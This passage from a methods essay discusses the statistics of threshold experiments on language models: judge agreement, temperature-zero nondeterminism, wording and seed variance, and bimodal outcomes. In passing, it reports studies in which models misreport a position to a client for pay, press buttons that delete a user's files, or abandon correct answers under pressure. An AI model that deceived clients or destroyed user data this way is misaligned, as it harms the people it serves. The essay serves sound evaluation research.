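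The majority label is also a poor target for a safety test. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the majority label is "refusal", and three responses will all be refusals 73% of the time. It takes 29 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the model comply at least once.

Extra responses cannot repair unreliable labels either. Larsen's sample-size figures used a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, which agreed with Haiku on 89.1% of responses from the two models that both judges labelled. Since both judges called most responses refusals, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

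κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

The two judges disagree in the cases where disagreement does the most harm. Of the 2,915 responses that Haiku labelled as full compliance, the Llama judge labelled 940 as refusals.

Using the same number of responses for every request is inefficient because labels are much less consistent for some kinds of request than for others. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen's finding that one response can mislead is sound, but three responses per request is not a safe general minimum.

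### Why temperature zero still varies

In Larsen's data, Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for only 17.6% of requests, although the same prompt should give the same text at temperature zero. The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away as it is added, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

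*LLM-42* (2026) explains how this affects the output. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size changes with demand. The graphics chips split long sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes the last digits of the token scores. When the top two scores are nearly equal, this can change which token scores highest, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Every later token then follows different text, so a tiny rounding difference can lead to a different answer.

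*The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that the same batch can produce the same result every time. But the other requests in the batch vary, and on a commercial service the researcher can neither see nor control them. Fixing the sampling seed doesn't remove this variation. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, other requests in the batch can even influence which parts a token uses.

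Thinking Machines released software routines whose results do not depend on the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that model-serving programs have begun to include them. The routines guarantee identical results only on the same hardware with the same software.

The number format a model runs in can also change its results. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Switching from 32-bit to either of two 16-bit formats, at temperature zero, changed about one label in ten, so they ran the whole study in 32-bit arithmetic. Many researchers run open models in 16-bit formats to save memory, so two teams using the same model and prompt can get different labels near a threshold.

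In a threshold experiment, 50 runs at temperature zero show how often rounding changes the answer, not the response rate. If all 50 agree, they provide about as much information as one run. Rounding matters most at the switch point, where the two leading answers are nearly tied. A researcher who wants the response curve should sample at the temperature at which people will use the model. If the reply is a single token and the model is open, its token probabilities give the curve without sampling.

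### When a hidden setting carries the effect

Changing a setting that looks irrelevant can remove an effect. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match good and bad words with the names of AI models. On the public website, it favoured its own name on 90% of words when the rival was Claude and on 98% when it was Gemini. Through the programming interface, with three times as many queries, the figures were 51% and 53%, about what chance would produce.

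Lehr and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the system prompt, the operator's instructions that a model receives before the user's message. On the website, this prompt reportedly begins with a statement that the model is ChatGPT. Adding one such line through the programming interface brought the preference back, at 91% and 94%. The original result and the failed repeat were both right for their own settings, and more samples would not have changed either.

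Their results also show how little separate answers to one prompt can differ. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it was Claude, it linked its real name with words such as "me" on 0.1% of items. The effect size was 46.6 standard deviations, in a field where 0.8 counts as large. The published figures imply that the standard deviation across 240 queries was only about one percentage point. An effect size that large mostly reflects how similar the answers were, and another 240 queries with the same prompt would have added almost no information.

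### What 500 responses are worth

Suppose a researcher tests ten wordings of the ticket prompt, with 50 responses to each at one fare. Treating these as 500 independent observations is pseudo-replication if the aim is to describe the model's behaviour across wordings, because responses to the same wording tend to agree. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of responses per wording and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance due to differences between wordings. With *m* = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, so the 500 responses carry as much information as about 32 independent ones (500/15.7). The standard error of the booking rate is about four times what the usual formula gives.

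| Wordings | Responses per wording | Total responses | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 23 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 32 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 |

With ten wordings, the equivalent number cannot exceed 10/ρ, or 33, however many responses the researcher collects. The first row applies to anyone who uses a single wording, as Keeling and colleagues did on each of their pain scales. Using a single wording is worse than that row shows, because the researcher cannot estimate ρ from it.

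A value of 0.3 is plausible near a switch. If the average booking rate is 50%, it means the rates for different wordings have a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. At fares where every wording leads to a booking, wording makes no difference, so no correction is needed. The design effect is therefore largest at the fares that determine the switch point.

None of this applies to a claim about one exact prompt. A company that will only use one fixed prompt can treat its 50 responses as 50 observations.

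Using a new wording for every response means that each wording is tested only once. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that with a single response per prompt, random variation between responses looks like an effect of the prompt. To separate the two, a researcher needs several wordings and several responses to each.

### Crossing wordings with samples

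In a crossed design, the researcher tests every wording at every level and collects several responses in each combination. Each wording then has its own response curve and its own switch point. If *s*ⱼ is the estimated switch point for wording *j*,

*s*ⱼ = μ + *a*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ

where μ is the average switch point over all suitable wordings, *a*ⱼ is the shift due to this wording, and *e*ⱼ is the error from having a limited number of responses. The variance of the estimated switch points is the sum of the variances of *a* and *e*. The fitted curves supply the second of these through their standard errors, so subtraction gives the first.

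Suppose the switch points for ten wordings of the ticket prompt have a standard deviation of €9, and each switch point has a standard error of €3. The variance due to wording is 81 − 9 = 72, which is a standard deviation of about €8.50. The average switch point has a standard error of 9/√10, or €2.85. Ignoring the variation between wordings would have given 3/√10, or €0.95.

Doubling the responses to each wording lowers the standard error only from €2.85 to €2.77, while doubling the number of wordings lowers it to €2.01. The 95% interval is about ±€6 for the average switch point, but about ±€20 for the switch point of one new wording. A repeat of the experiment that uses one new wording and finds a switch point €15 away therefore doesn't contradict the original result.

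The spread between wordings is hard to estimate. With ten wordings, the true standard deviation could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with four, from 0.6 to 3.7 times.

A mixed model does the same job in one step. It fits a logistic curve to all the responses but lets each wording have its own shift *u*ⱼ in the intercept and *v*ⱼ in the slope:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *u*ⱼ + (β₁ + *v*ⱼ)*x*

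The switch point for wording *j* is −(β₀ + *u*ⱼ)/(β₁ + *v*ⱼ), where *u*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are that wording's shifts in the intercept and slope. Together, the shifts show whether wording changes the location of the switch, its sharpness or both. If the experiment also uses several scenarios, such as trains, flights and hotels, the model includes separate shifts for each scenario and each combination of wording and scenario.

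Kishore's (2026) tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* shows how repeated runs can mislead when the wording and model stay the same. Three simulated models score 120 short texts under four wordings of the instructions, five times each. Repeated runs of the same model and wording have reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When differences between wordings and models count as error, the reliability of a single score is 0.74. Five runs with the same wording and model raise it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances used to simulate the data, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

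Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied a similar analysis to real data. In tests of safety and of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety test, the choice of judge explained 43.8% of the variance on its own, while the wording of the judge's instructions explained less than 0.5% on its own and another 12.4% through its interaction with the choice of judge. A small pilot that tests every combination of the things a researcher might reasonably change can show which source dominates. Messing projected that using three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Going on to five wordings and eight repeats, at 120 times the cost, would gain only another 5%.

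Aamir and Bin Adil wrote five versions of each kind of objection but paired each of their 568 questions with only one version per kind. This takes fewer trials than using all five and is enough to average over wordings, but it cannot show whether the answer to a particular question would change with the wording.

### How pooling turns sharp switches into a gradual one

Averaging over wordings gives a better estimate of the location and a worse one of the sharpness. Suppose that each wording has a steep curve in the shape of the normal distribution. With wording *j*, the probability of booking at fare *x* is

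*p*ⱼ(*x*) = Φ((*c*ⱼ − *x*) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *c*ⱼ is the switch point for that wording and σ sets the steepness. This is the same as saying that the model books whenever *x* + σ*Z* is below *c*ⱼ, where *Z* is a standard normal variable that takes a new value for each response. Let the switch points also vary normally between wordings, so that *c*ⱼ = *c* + τ*U*, where *U* is another standard normal variable. The model then books whenever

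σ*Z* − τ*U* < *c* − *x*

The left side is a sum of two independent normal variables, so it is normal with variance σ² + τ². The booking rate averaged over all wordings is therefore

*p*(*x*) = Φ((*c* − *x*) / √(σ² + τ²))

The average curve has the same shape and a central switch point, but it is less steep. A normal curve goes from 90% to 10% over 2.56 standard deviations. Multiplying through by that number gives the rule in terms of the transition width:

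pooled width = √(*w*² + *s*²)

Here *w* is the transition width for a single wording, and *s* is 2.56τ, the width of the range that contains the middle 80% of the switch points. Using the standard deviation for *s* instead would make the pooled width too small. The rule is a close approximation for logistic curves.

If each wording has a width of €10 and the switch points have a standard deviation of €20, then *s* is €51 and the pooled curve has a width of €52. The "Gradual, same place" column of the ticket table, with its width of €70, could come from a single gradual curve or equally from wordings that each switch within €10, at fares with a standard deviation of €27. As with the ten AI models that each stop booking at a different fare, the two cases can be distinguished only by looking at the separate curves, which is another reason to collect several responses per wording.

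A researcher who mixes many wordings should report the typical width within a wording separately from the spread of the switch points between wordings. The same applies to results pooled over different temperatures.

### Thresholds that move with the prompt

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) reports a threshold that failed to carry over from one set of sentences to another. In the experiment, 32 copies of Llama 3.1 8B exchanged messages for eight rounds about whether a claim on climate change was true. Fukushima first measured a single copy with 31,824 queries. The copy's chance of choosing the correct side followed a logistic curve in the messages it had read. The claim set the starting point of the curve, and so determined how much support from the messages the model needed to reach a 50% chance of choosing correctly.

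Fukushima used these measurements to calculate a threshold and registered it before running any group. The prediction was that if the copies read fewer than 6.4 of the 31 others on average, the group would reach the right answer whatever its members believed at the start. In 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time under every condition. Even when 24 of the 32 copies began on the correct side, it won only 28% to 45% of the runs.

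The response to messages had been measured correctly, but the starting points differed between the claims used in the measurements and those used in the group runs. With no messages to read, the average log-odds of a correct answer were 0.94 (a probability of about 72%) for the 17 claims in the measurements, but between 0.16 and 0.55 (54% to 63%) for the four claims in the group runs. When Fukushima put in the starting point for each claim, the same equations reproduced the outcomes. The short runs also blurred the predicted threshold, but they cannot explain the whole failure. In the eight-round runs where the copies read least and most began on the wrong side, the original equations predicted a wrong consensus 0.1% of the time, but it happened 75% of the time.

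Fukushima had picked the 17 claims because the model was nearly neutral about them under a bare prompt, but adding the surrounding lines about a persona and an inbox spread their starting points over 3.5 units of log-odds.

Claims differ in content as well as wording, so Fukushima also rewrote the four false claims as denials. These kept the underlying facts the same, but they were not paraphrases because they swapped which answer was correct. Between 0% and 43% of the copies ended on the correct side for the original claims, compared with 98% to 100% for the denials. The groups had drifted towards agreeing with whatever the sentence asserted.

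The correction to the Llama predictions came after the results, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. A second model, Qwen 3 8B, provides a better test. Fukushima measured single copies on eight further claims before running the groups, and the calculated behaviour matched in 15 of 16 conditions. The method of calculation was settled later, but the calculation used no group results. So individual thresholds can be predictable when measured for the exact sentence in use. The preference for assertions may not extend to larger models, since Fukushima did not detect it in single queries to a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

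True paraphrases can also change how often a model gives a response, from almost never to always. In *Read, Then Shade?* (2026), Hasani Balyani told models that could see images to report a red circle's position to a client, and said they would be paid most for a report three units off. Some prompts gave the position in words and others only showed the picture. With the original payment sentence, Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave the false report in all 120 scenes when it had the position in words, and in 87 when it had to read the picture.

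Hasani Balyani then fixed a protocol in advance and repeated the comparison with five paraphrases of the payment sentence. The gap between words and pictures was significant for four of them, but the number of false reports with the position in words ranged from 7 to 120 out of 120. Under the fifth paraphrase, the model almost never misreported in either condition, which left little room for a gap. A larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, gave the false report every time under every paraphrase. For the smaller model, the comparison between conditions was fairly robust, even though the level of misreporting changed greatly with the wording. A threshold's location depends on that level, so it is less robust than a comparison between conditions.

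The order of the options can matter just as much. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a "pain direction" to Qwen2.5-32B. This direction is a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from similar text. While it was being added, the model chose between a button that promised relief but deleted something belonging to the user and a button that did nothing.

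| What the relief button deletes | Relief described first | Relief described second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's files | 67.3% | 9.4% | 38.4% |
| The user's photographs | 92.1% | 15.8% | 54.0% |

Without the added activity, the model never pressed either harmful button in either order. So the intervention changed its behaviour, but Ferrara concludes that much of the change was a shift towards the first option. At this strength, the model is past the switch point in one order and well short of it in the other, so a study that used only one order could confidently report either result, depending on the order it used.

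Averaging over the two orders is fairer but can create a curve that neither order has. If each order switches sharply at a different point, the average falls to about 50%, stays there until the second switch, and then falls again. The pooling rule's normal approximation does not apply here, because there are only two switch points and they may be far apart. With only two orders, a researcher can run both equally often and report them separately.

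### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

Researchers disagree about how much wording affects current models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the listed options. When another model judged whether its written answers were right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

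That is strong evidence of an artefact in this case, but average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and on the hardest science questions the figure was 48%. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, but a threshold experiment that uses one scenario has no other scenarios to offset a change caused by wording.

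In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers, by paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra characters or irrelevant context. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers were correct, and a single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

Those figures are upper limits on the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so random variation between runs counts as sensitivity to the prompt. For each type of change they also reported the drop to the worst version, which exaggerates the loss in the same way as choosing the best cut-off. Paraphrases lowered accuracy least, by an average of 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 1.2 for six open-weight models, though GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. Typos and other changes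 to individual words reduced the accuracy of all eight models by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because paraphrasing a question rarely changes a model's average accuracy by much, while small errors and changes of format can.

Experiments on behaviour give a similarly mixed picture:

- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts that pose choices such as whether to shelter a dog or a painting first, and found no reliable shift in four models.
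- In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), three kinds of instruction made three models reason for longer under every paraphrase, but the size of one effect ranged from 3.0 to 6.7 times the baseline.
- Under social pressure to change a correct answer, models varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between wordings, according to *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026).
- Aamir and Bin Adil had reported that different kinds of objection affected Llama 3.2 1B differently. The difference disappeared when they averaged over five wordings of each.

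These results depend on how carefully researchers choose their wordings. For the dog-and-painting prompts, two judges had to accept every rewrite as equivalent in meaning, faithful to the task, natural and substantially different. Nobody looked at the tested models' answers when choosing which rewrites to keep. Aamir and Bin Adil found that some of their paraphrases were less interchangeable than they seemed. When a paraphrase did not explicitly ask the model to reconsider, the model often responded to the objection instead of returning to the question, and an automatic judge counted many of those replies as abandoned answers.

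When a switch point moves with the wording, the easiest check is to read and rescore the saved responses. One wording may lead the ticket model to write "I have reserved your seat" and another may lead it to write "Booked". A program that searches only for "Booked" will then find different thresholds even if the model behaves the same way under both wordings. If the switch point still moves after the program rescores every response and accepts both phrases, the model's behaviour differs between the wordings.

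## Repeating the training with new random seeds

New samples, settings and wordings all test the same trained model. When results are plotted against model size and each size was trained only once, the difference between two neighbouring sizes combines the effect of size with chance variation between the two training runs. Collecting more responses from the same two models can't separate these effects. Using the same training seed at every size doesn't help either because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, one seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

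### One run at each size

Suppose a training run either learns a skill or doesn't, and the chance of success is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five model sizes, each four times as large as the one before. The chance rises by the same amount at every step, so there is no threshold. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see a clean jump if every run fails up to some size and every larger run succeeds. The probability of a clean jump between the second and third sizes is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.198.

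| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Clean jump between sizes 1 and 2 | 8.5% |
| Clean jump between sizes 2 and 3 | 19.8% |
| Clean jump between sizes 3 and 4 | 19.8% |
| Clean jump between sizes 4 and 5 | 8.5% |
| All five succeed or all five fail | 1.9% |
| A success followed by a failure at a larger size | 41.4% |

A clean jump appears in 57% of experiments. When two researchers both see one, they place it in the same gap only 29% of the time, and their estimates can differ by a factor of 64 in model size. A researcher who dismisses a large model's failure as a botched run and retrains it will see clean jumps even more often.

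Training three models at each size and reporting the majority result raises the chance of a clean jump to 74%. With hundreds of runs at each size, the majority result would still jump, from failure at the two smallest sizes to success at the two largest. Only the share of successful runs at each size, which rises from 10% to 90% in equal steps, would show that the change is gradual.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

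Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in real training runs. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. They varied the number of layers in one series and the width of each layer in another. They also trained models to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on 60, with 250 seeds at each size. Each addition run took at most six hours on one graphics chip, which made this many repeats practical.

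The two counting examples, one with a sudden jump and one with an almost straight line, were the extremes of 250 seeds ranked by two scores that Srivastava and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond the Imitation Game*. They therefore show that both shapes can occur, but not how common either is. Each "series" is also a chance combination of unrelated runs, as in the worked example. It jumps when one run belongs to the failure cluster and the next to the success cluster. It looks smooth when neighbouring runs come from the same cluster and that cluster gradually improves.

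On the addition task, both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually around the size where the most common result jumped. The average over all runs was also fairly smooth, but it can rise either because more runs succeed or because the successful runs become more accurate.

The counting task shows how misleading that average can be. As the models got wider, average accuracy fell and then rose because the share of successful runs, those above 50% accuracy, temporarily dropped. Average accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout, but the overall average makes extra width look harmful up to a point.

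### The size at which success becomes possible

On the counting task, single-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths used in training but always failed on long sequences, however wide the models were. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers in one series, or two attention heads per layer in the other. (Attention heads are the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to draw on.) Zhao and colleagues call the point where success becomes possible the minimum capacity for the task.

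They located the minimum capacity by measuring how far the distribution of results at each size was from the distribution at the largest size. The distance dropped sharply at the minimum capacity and then shrank gradually, even at the larger size where the most common result jumped. Success therefore becomes possible at one size and becomes the usual result at a larger one. A researcher with one run per size may see a jump anywhere between those two sizes, or beyond them, and report it as the size the skill requires.

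The minimum capacity is an estimate. If all 200 runs at some size fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so more seeds might reveal successes in smaller models. Depth comes only in whole layers, so nobody can test a depth between two and three layers. The models were trained for a fixed number of steps, and some smaller ones might succeed with longer training.

### Why the clusters survive a continuous metric

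Exact-match scoring can exaggerate clustering. Models that get 80%, 85% and 90% of digits right all score below 2% on 40-digit answers if their errors are independent, so they look like one group of failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the addition models by loss. For each answer they took the highest loss on any token, because most tokens are easy and an average over the whole answer would hide a single token with high loss. They then averaged these values over the test set. The resulting score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities.

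Under the continuous metric, the models still formed two clusters at the sizes where accuracy had formed two. A continuous metric can remove a gap created by the scoring, but not one that exists because few models fall in the middle. Most of these models had either learned a procedure that works beyond the training lengths or failed to learn one. On the counting task, the failures were more spread out. At one depth, where about a quarter of runs failed, their losses formed a broad hump instead of a sharp peak.

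### Answer formats and grammar

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues simulated new runs with two Qwen2.5 models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

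With 5% examination questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. Guessing gives 25%, so the split mostly separates models that give a valid answer letter from models that don't, and is little evidence of how well they know the subjects. The loss on the examination questions was also bimodal, and it separated low scorers with similar accuracy into clusters. The ordinary training loss of the same kind of models had a single smooth peak, so noisy training in general does not explain the split.

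At the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better in every run. At lower shares of examination questions, its results fell into two groups. This comparison used only 20 seeds per mixture. Using a larger model therefore shifted the range of mixtures where results were split, but did not eliminate it.

In the third experiment, 80 models per setting, each with a different random seed, learned to turn English statements into questions. The training questions fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the second rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and zero if it always follows the other.

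With three layers, the runs formed a single cluster around 70% because individual models applied the rules inconsistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored zero because each model consistently followed one of two rules. The extra layers therefore made each model more consistent but made the result of a new run harder to predict.

### What a mean with error bars hides

Two very different sets of runs can have the same mean. Ten models average 70% if each scores 70%, but also if seven score 100% and three score zero, even though no model in the second set scores near 70%. The standard deviation would be larger in the second set, but a large standard deviation does not show whether the scores form two clusters or one broad group.

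A single training run can make bad luck look like a real boundary. Sahu and Pandey (2026) report making this mistake in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*. They were training a 35-billion-parameter web agent to click a "Remote" filter on a job site. In an early draft, they reported no correct clicks in 14 cases and concluded that training could not fix the problem. They then trained the agent five times and tested it on new screens, where it clicked correctly in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of cases. Over ten runs, about 40% of the results were near 9% and the rest were near 80%. If four runs had scored exactly 9% and six exactly 80%, the mean would be 52%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 78% that contained none of the ten results.

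When Sahu and Pandey crossed eight training seeds with three fresh collections of training examples, the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. On the "Remote" task, the choice of examples accounted for 48%, and much of the rest was variation that neither factor explained. One configuration, retrained unchanged, scored 5% and then 86%. Drawing subsets from a single collection, instead of collecting new examples, halved the standard deviation and made the failing cluster disappear. Repeating the training with only a new seed can therefore miss most of the variation, so testing a claim about a training method requires new data as well.

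### Testing for two clusters

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the *dip test*, the usual test for more than one peak. For every score, the researcher plots the share of runs at or below it. If the distribution has one peak, this cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve of that shape.

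According to Mächler, in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, the dip is at least 1/(2*n*) for *n* different scores and never exceeds 0.25, the value for two equal groups of identical scores. The *p*-value is the share of random samples from a flat distribution that have a dip at least as large as the observed one. A flat distribution is the borderline case because it is thought to produce larger dips than any other distribution without a second peak, at least in large samples. *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012) reports that the standard table is based on about a million simulated samples for each sample size.

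If every run in a cluster has the same score and the smaller cluster holds a share *a* of the runs, the dip is *a*/2. Comparing that with the critical values gives the approximate number of seeds the test needs.

| Runs | Fewest runs in the smaller cluster for *p* < 0.05 | Chance of detection if 10% of runs fail | If 30% fail | If 50% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 62% | 89% |
| 50 | 8 | 12% | 99% | over 99% |
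| 200 | 15 | about 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

Ten runs are often enough to detect two clusters when about half the runs fail, but detecting a cluster that contains a tenth of the runs takes about 200. Real clusters have some width, so detecting them takes more runs. Sahu and Pandey's results gave a *p*-value of 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten. They say the second result rejects a single peak, but 0.07 is above the usual 0.05 cutoff. A two-cluster model fit better by 13 BIC points, which is better support for their conclusion. For the Qwen models trained on 10% examination questions, Zhao and colleagues had 80 runs and a *p*-value below 0.001.

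A non-significant dip test is weak evidence of a single cluster. In a simulation in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, two equal bell-shaped clusters had to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart before the test usually detected them, even with 31,000 points. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends combining the dip test with a coefficient based on the distribution's shape and looking at the plot when the two disagree. With ten or twenty runs, plotting each as a dot takes no more space than a mean with error bars and shows any obvious split. The researcher should also report the share of runs in each cluster, because that share is what changes with size.

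### Do large models behave the same way?

The evidence for bimodal results comes mostly from small models and simple skills. The Qwen experiment used larger models, but replacing their upper layers is a poor substitute for training from scratch. The lower layers kept their trained weights, and the further training had to restore a skill that the intact models already had. The results could vary less than they would with full retraining, because most of the starting weights are the same, or they could vary more, because the damage is artificial.

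Larger models may be more consistent across seeds in general. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models moved closer together again, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so an uncommon skill may still depend on the seed even when predictions on ordinary text do not.

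Even a large model's results can still vary with the seed in further training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Two of them averaged 76.2 and 68.7 on the same tests, and the variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or method in the study. Three runs are too few to estimate that variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

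### When retraining is too expensive

Researchers who cannot retrain a model have three partial substitutes. The first is to test several checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in one training run. If the threshold moves a lot between neighbouring checkpoints, a single estimate from the final model is unreliable. A stable threshold is less informative, because checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and most of their training.

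Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained a public collection of models from different seeds and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on individual multiple-choice answers. Agreement between models from different seeds stayed at about 0.5 from around step 10,000 onwards, while agreement between earlier checkpoints and the final model of the same run kept rising until the end of training. Comparing late checkpoints of one run therefore understates how much a new seed would change the answers.

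Partial re-initialisation, as in the Qwen experiment, gives more variety for a fraction of the compute that full training needs. Researchers can use it to test whether further training reliably produces a behaviour, but not to find the model size at which the behaviour would first appear in models trained from scratch. They can check how much the choice of layers matters by re-initialising different ones and comparing the spread of results.

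The third option is to use models that others have already trained from several seeds. PolyPythias has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Van der Wal and colleagues list other collections, including 25 versions of the language model BERT and ten GPT-2 models in two sizes. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models but did not release their checkpoints. These collections let researchers repeat a threshold experiment without any training, but only for behaviours that small models have. Because PolyPythias has only five sizes, it also lets researchers locate a switch only to within a wide range of sizes.

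Average benchmark scores in PolyPythias were mostly consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters and both with sudden spikes in the training loss. This is compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who found clusters in particular skills but not in the general training loss. Stable benchmark averages therefore don't show that a threshold in a single skill will hold up across seeds.

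In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same public models to study individual skills. One task was to complete the second copy of a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 74%. The successful models learned the task at widely different points in training, with larger ones learning it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so the change was not created by using a pass-or-fail metric. Those checkpoints were up to 1,000 steps apart, so the rise could have been smooth between them.

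These results suggest why the share of successful runs rises gradually with model size. A run succeeds if it learns the skill before training stops. If the learning time varies between seeds and is shorter on average in larger models, a larger share of runs will succeed as size increases. The size at which half the runs succeed then depends on how long the researcher trains them, so a reported size threshold should include the training length.

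### A transition with predictable timing

Some abrupt changes during training vary much less between seeds. An *induction head* is an attention head that completes repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is A, the head makes B more likely. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the onset of these heads depends mainly on two settings. The batch size *B* is the number of text chunks the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size *C* is the number of tokens in each chunk. The number of updates before the heads begin to form is approximately

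*U* = *e*^13.263 / (*B*^0.369 *C*^0.616)

Doubling the batch size makes the heads appear after about 23% fewer updates. Each update then covers twice as much text, so the model has been trained on about 55% more tokens by the time they appear.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,890 | 3,210 |
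| 512 | 1,024 | 805 | 813 |

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to about 7 billion parameters, and adding model size to the formula did not improve the prediction. They report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onset in tokens. That figure overstates how well the formula predicts onset, because converting updates to tokens multiplies the predicted and observed values by the same batch and context sizes. A better check is to fit the formula to four fifths of the models and predict the rest. In that test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance on the main measure of the heads.

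The experiment covered only six combinations of settings, with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the onset between seeds was 2% to 16% of the number of updates, while the average onset differed between combinations by a factor of 25. A researcher can use the formula to calculate the onset for new settings before training starts, so even one run with those settings is a real test of the formula. One new run provides very little evidence about a skill that models learn with some seeds but not others.

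Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task also relies on copying, yet its timing varied widely between seeds. Aoyama and colleagues looked for the strongest copying head on random repeated sequences, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model first answered one particular prompt correctly. Baherwani and colleagues also found that a single model first answered different prompts for the same task correctly at different times, and they suggest that a model may learn a procedure before it learns when to apply it. If so, the onset of the copying mechanism could be predictable even though the first correct answer to a given prompt is not.

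## Finding out whether the task, the scoring or the instrument makes the boundary

To catch an error like the counting program missing three-digit fares, a researcher has to change the suspected part of the set-up and see whether the boundary moves. The collapse on puzzles reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* is a useful case because critics, other teams and the original researchers each changed a different part of the set-up.

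### The puzzle collapse

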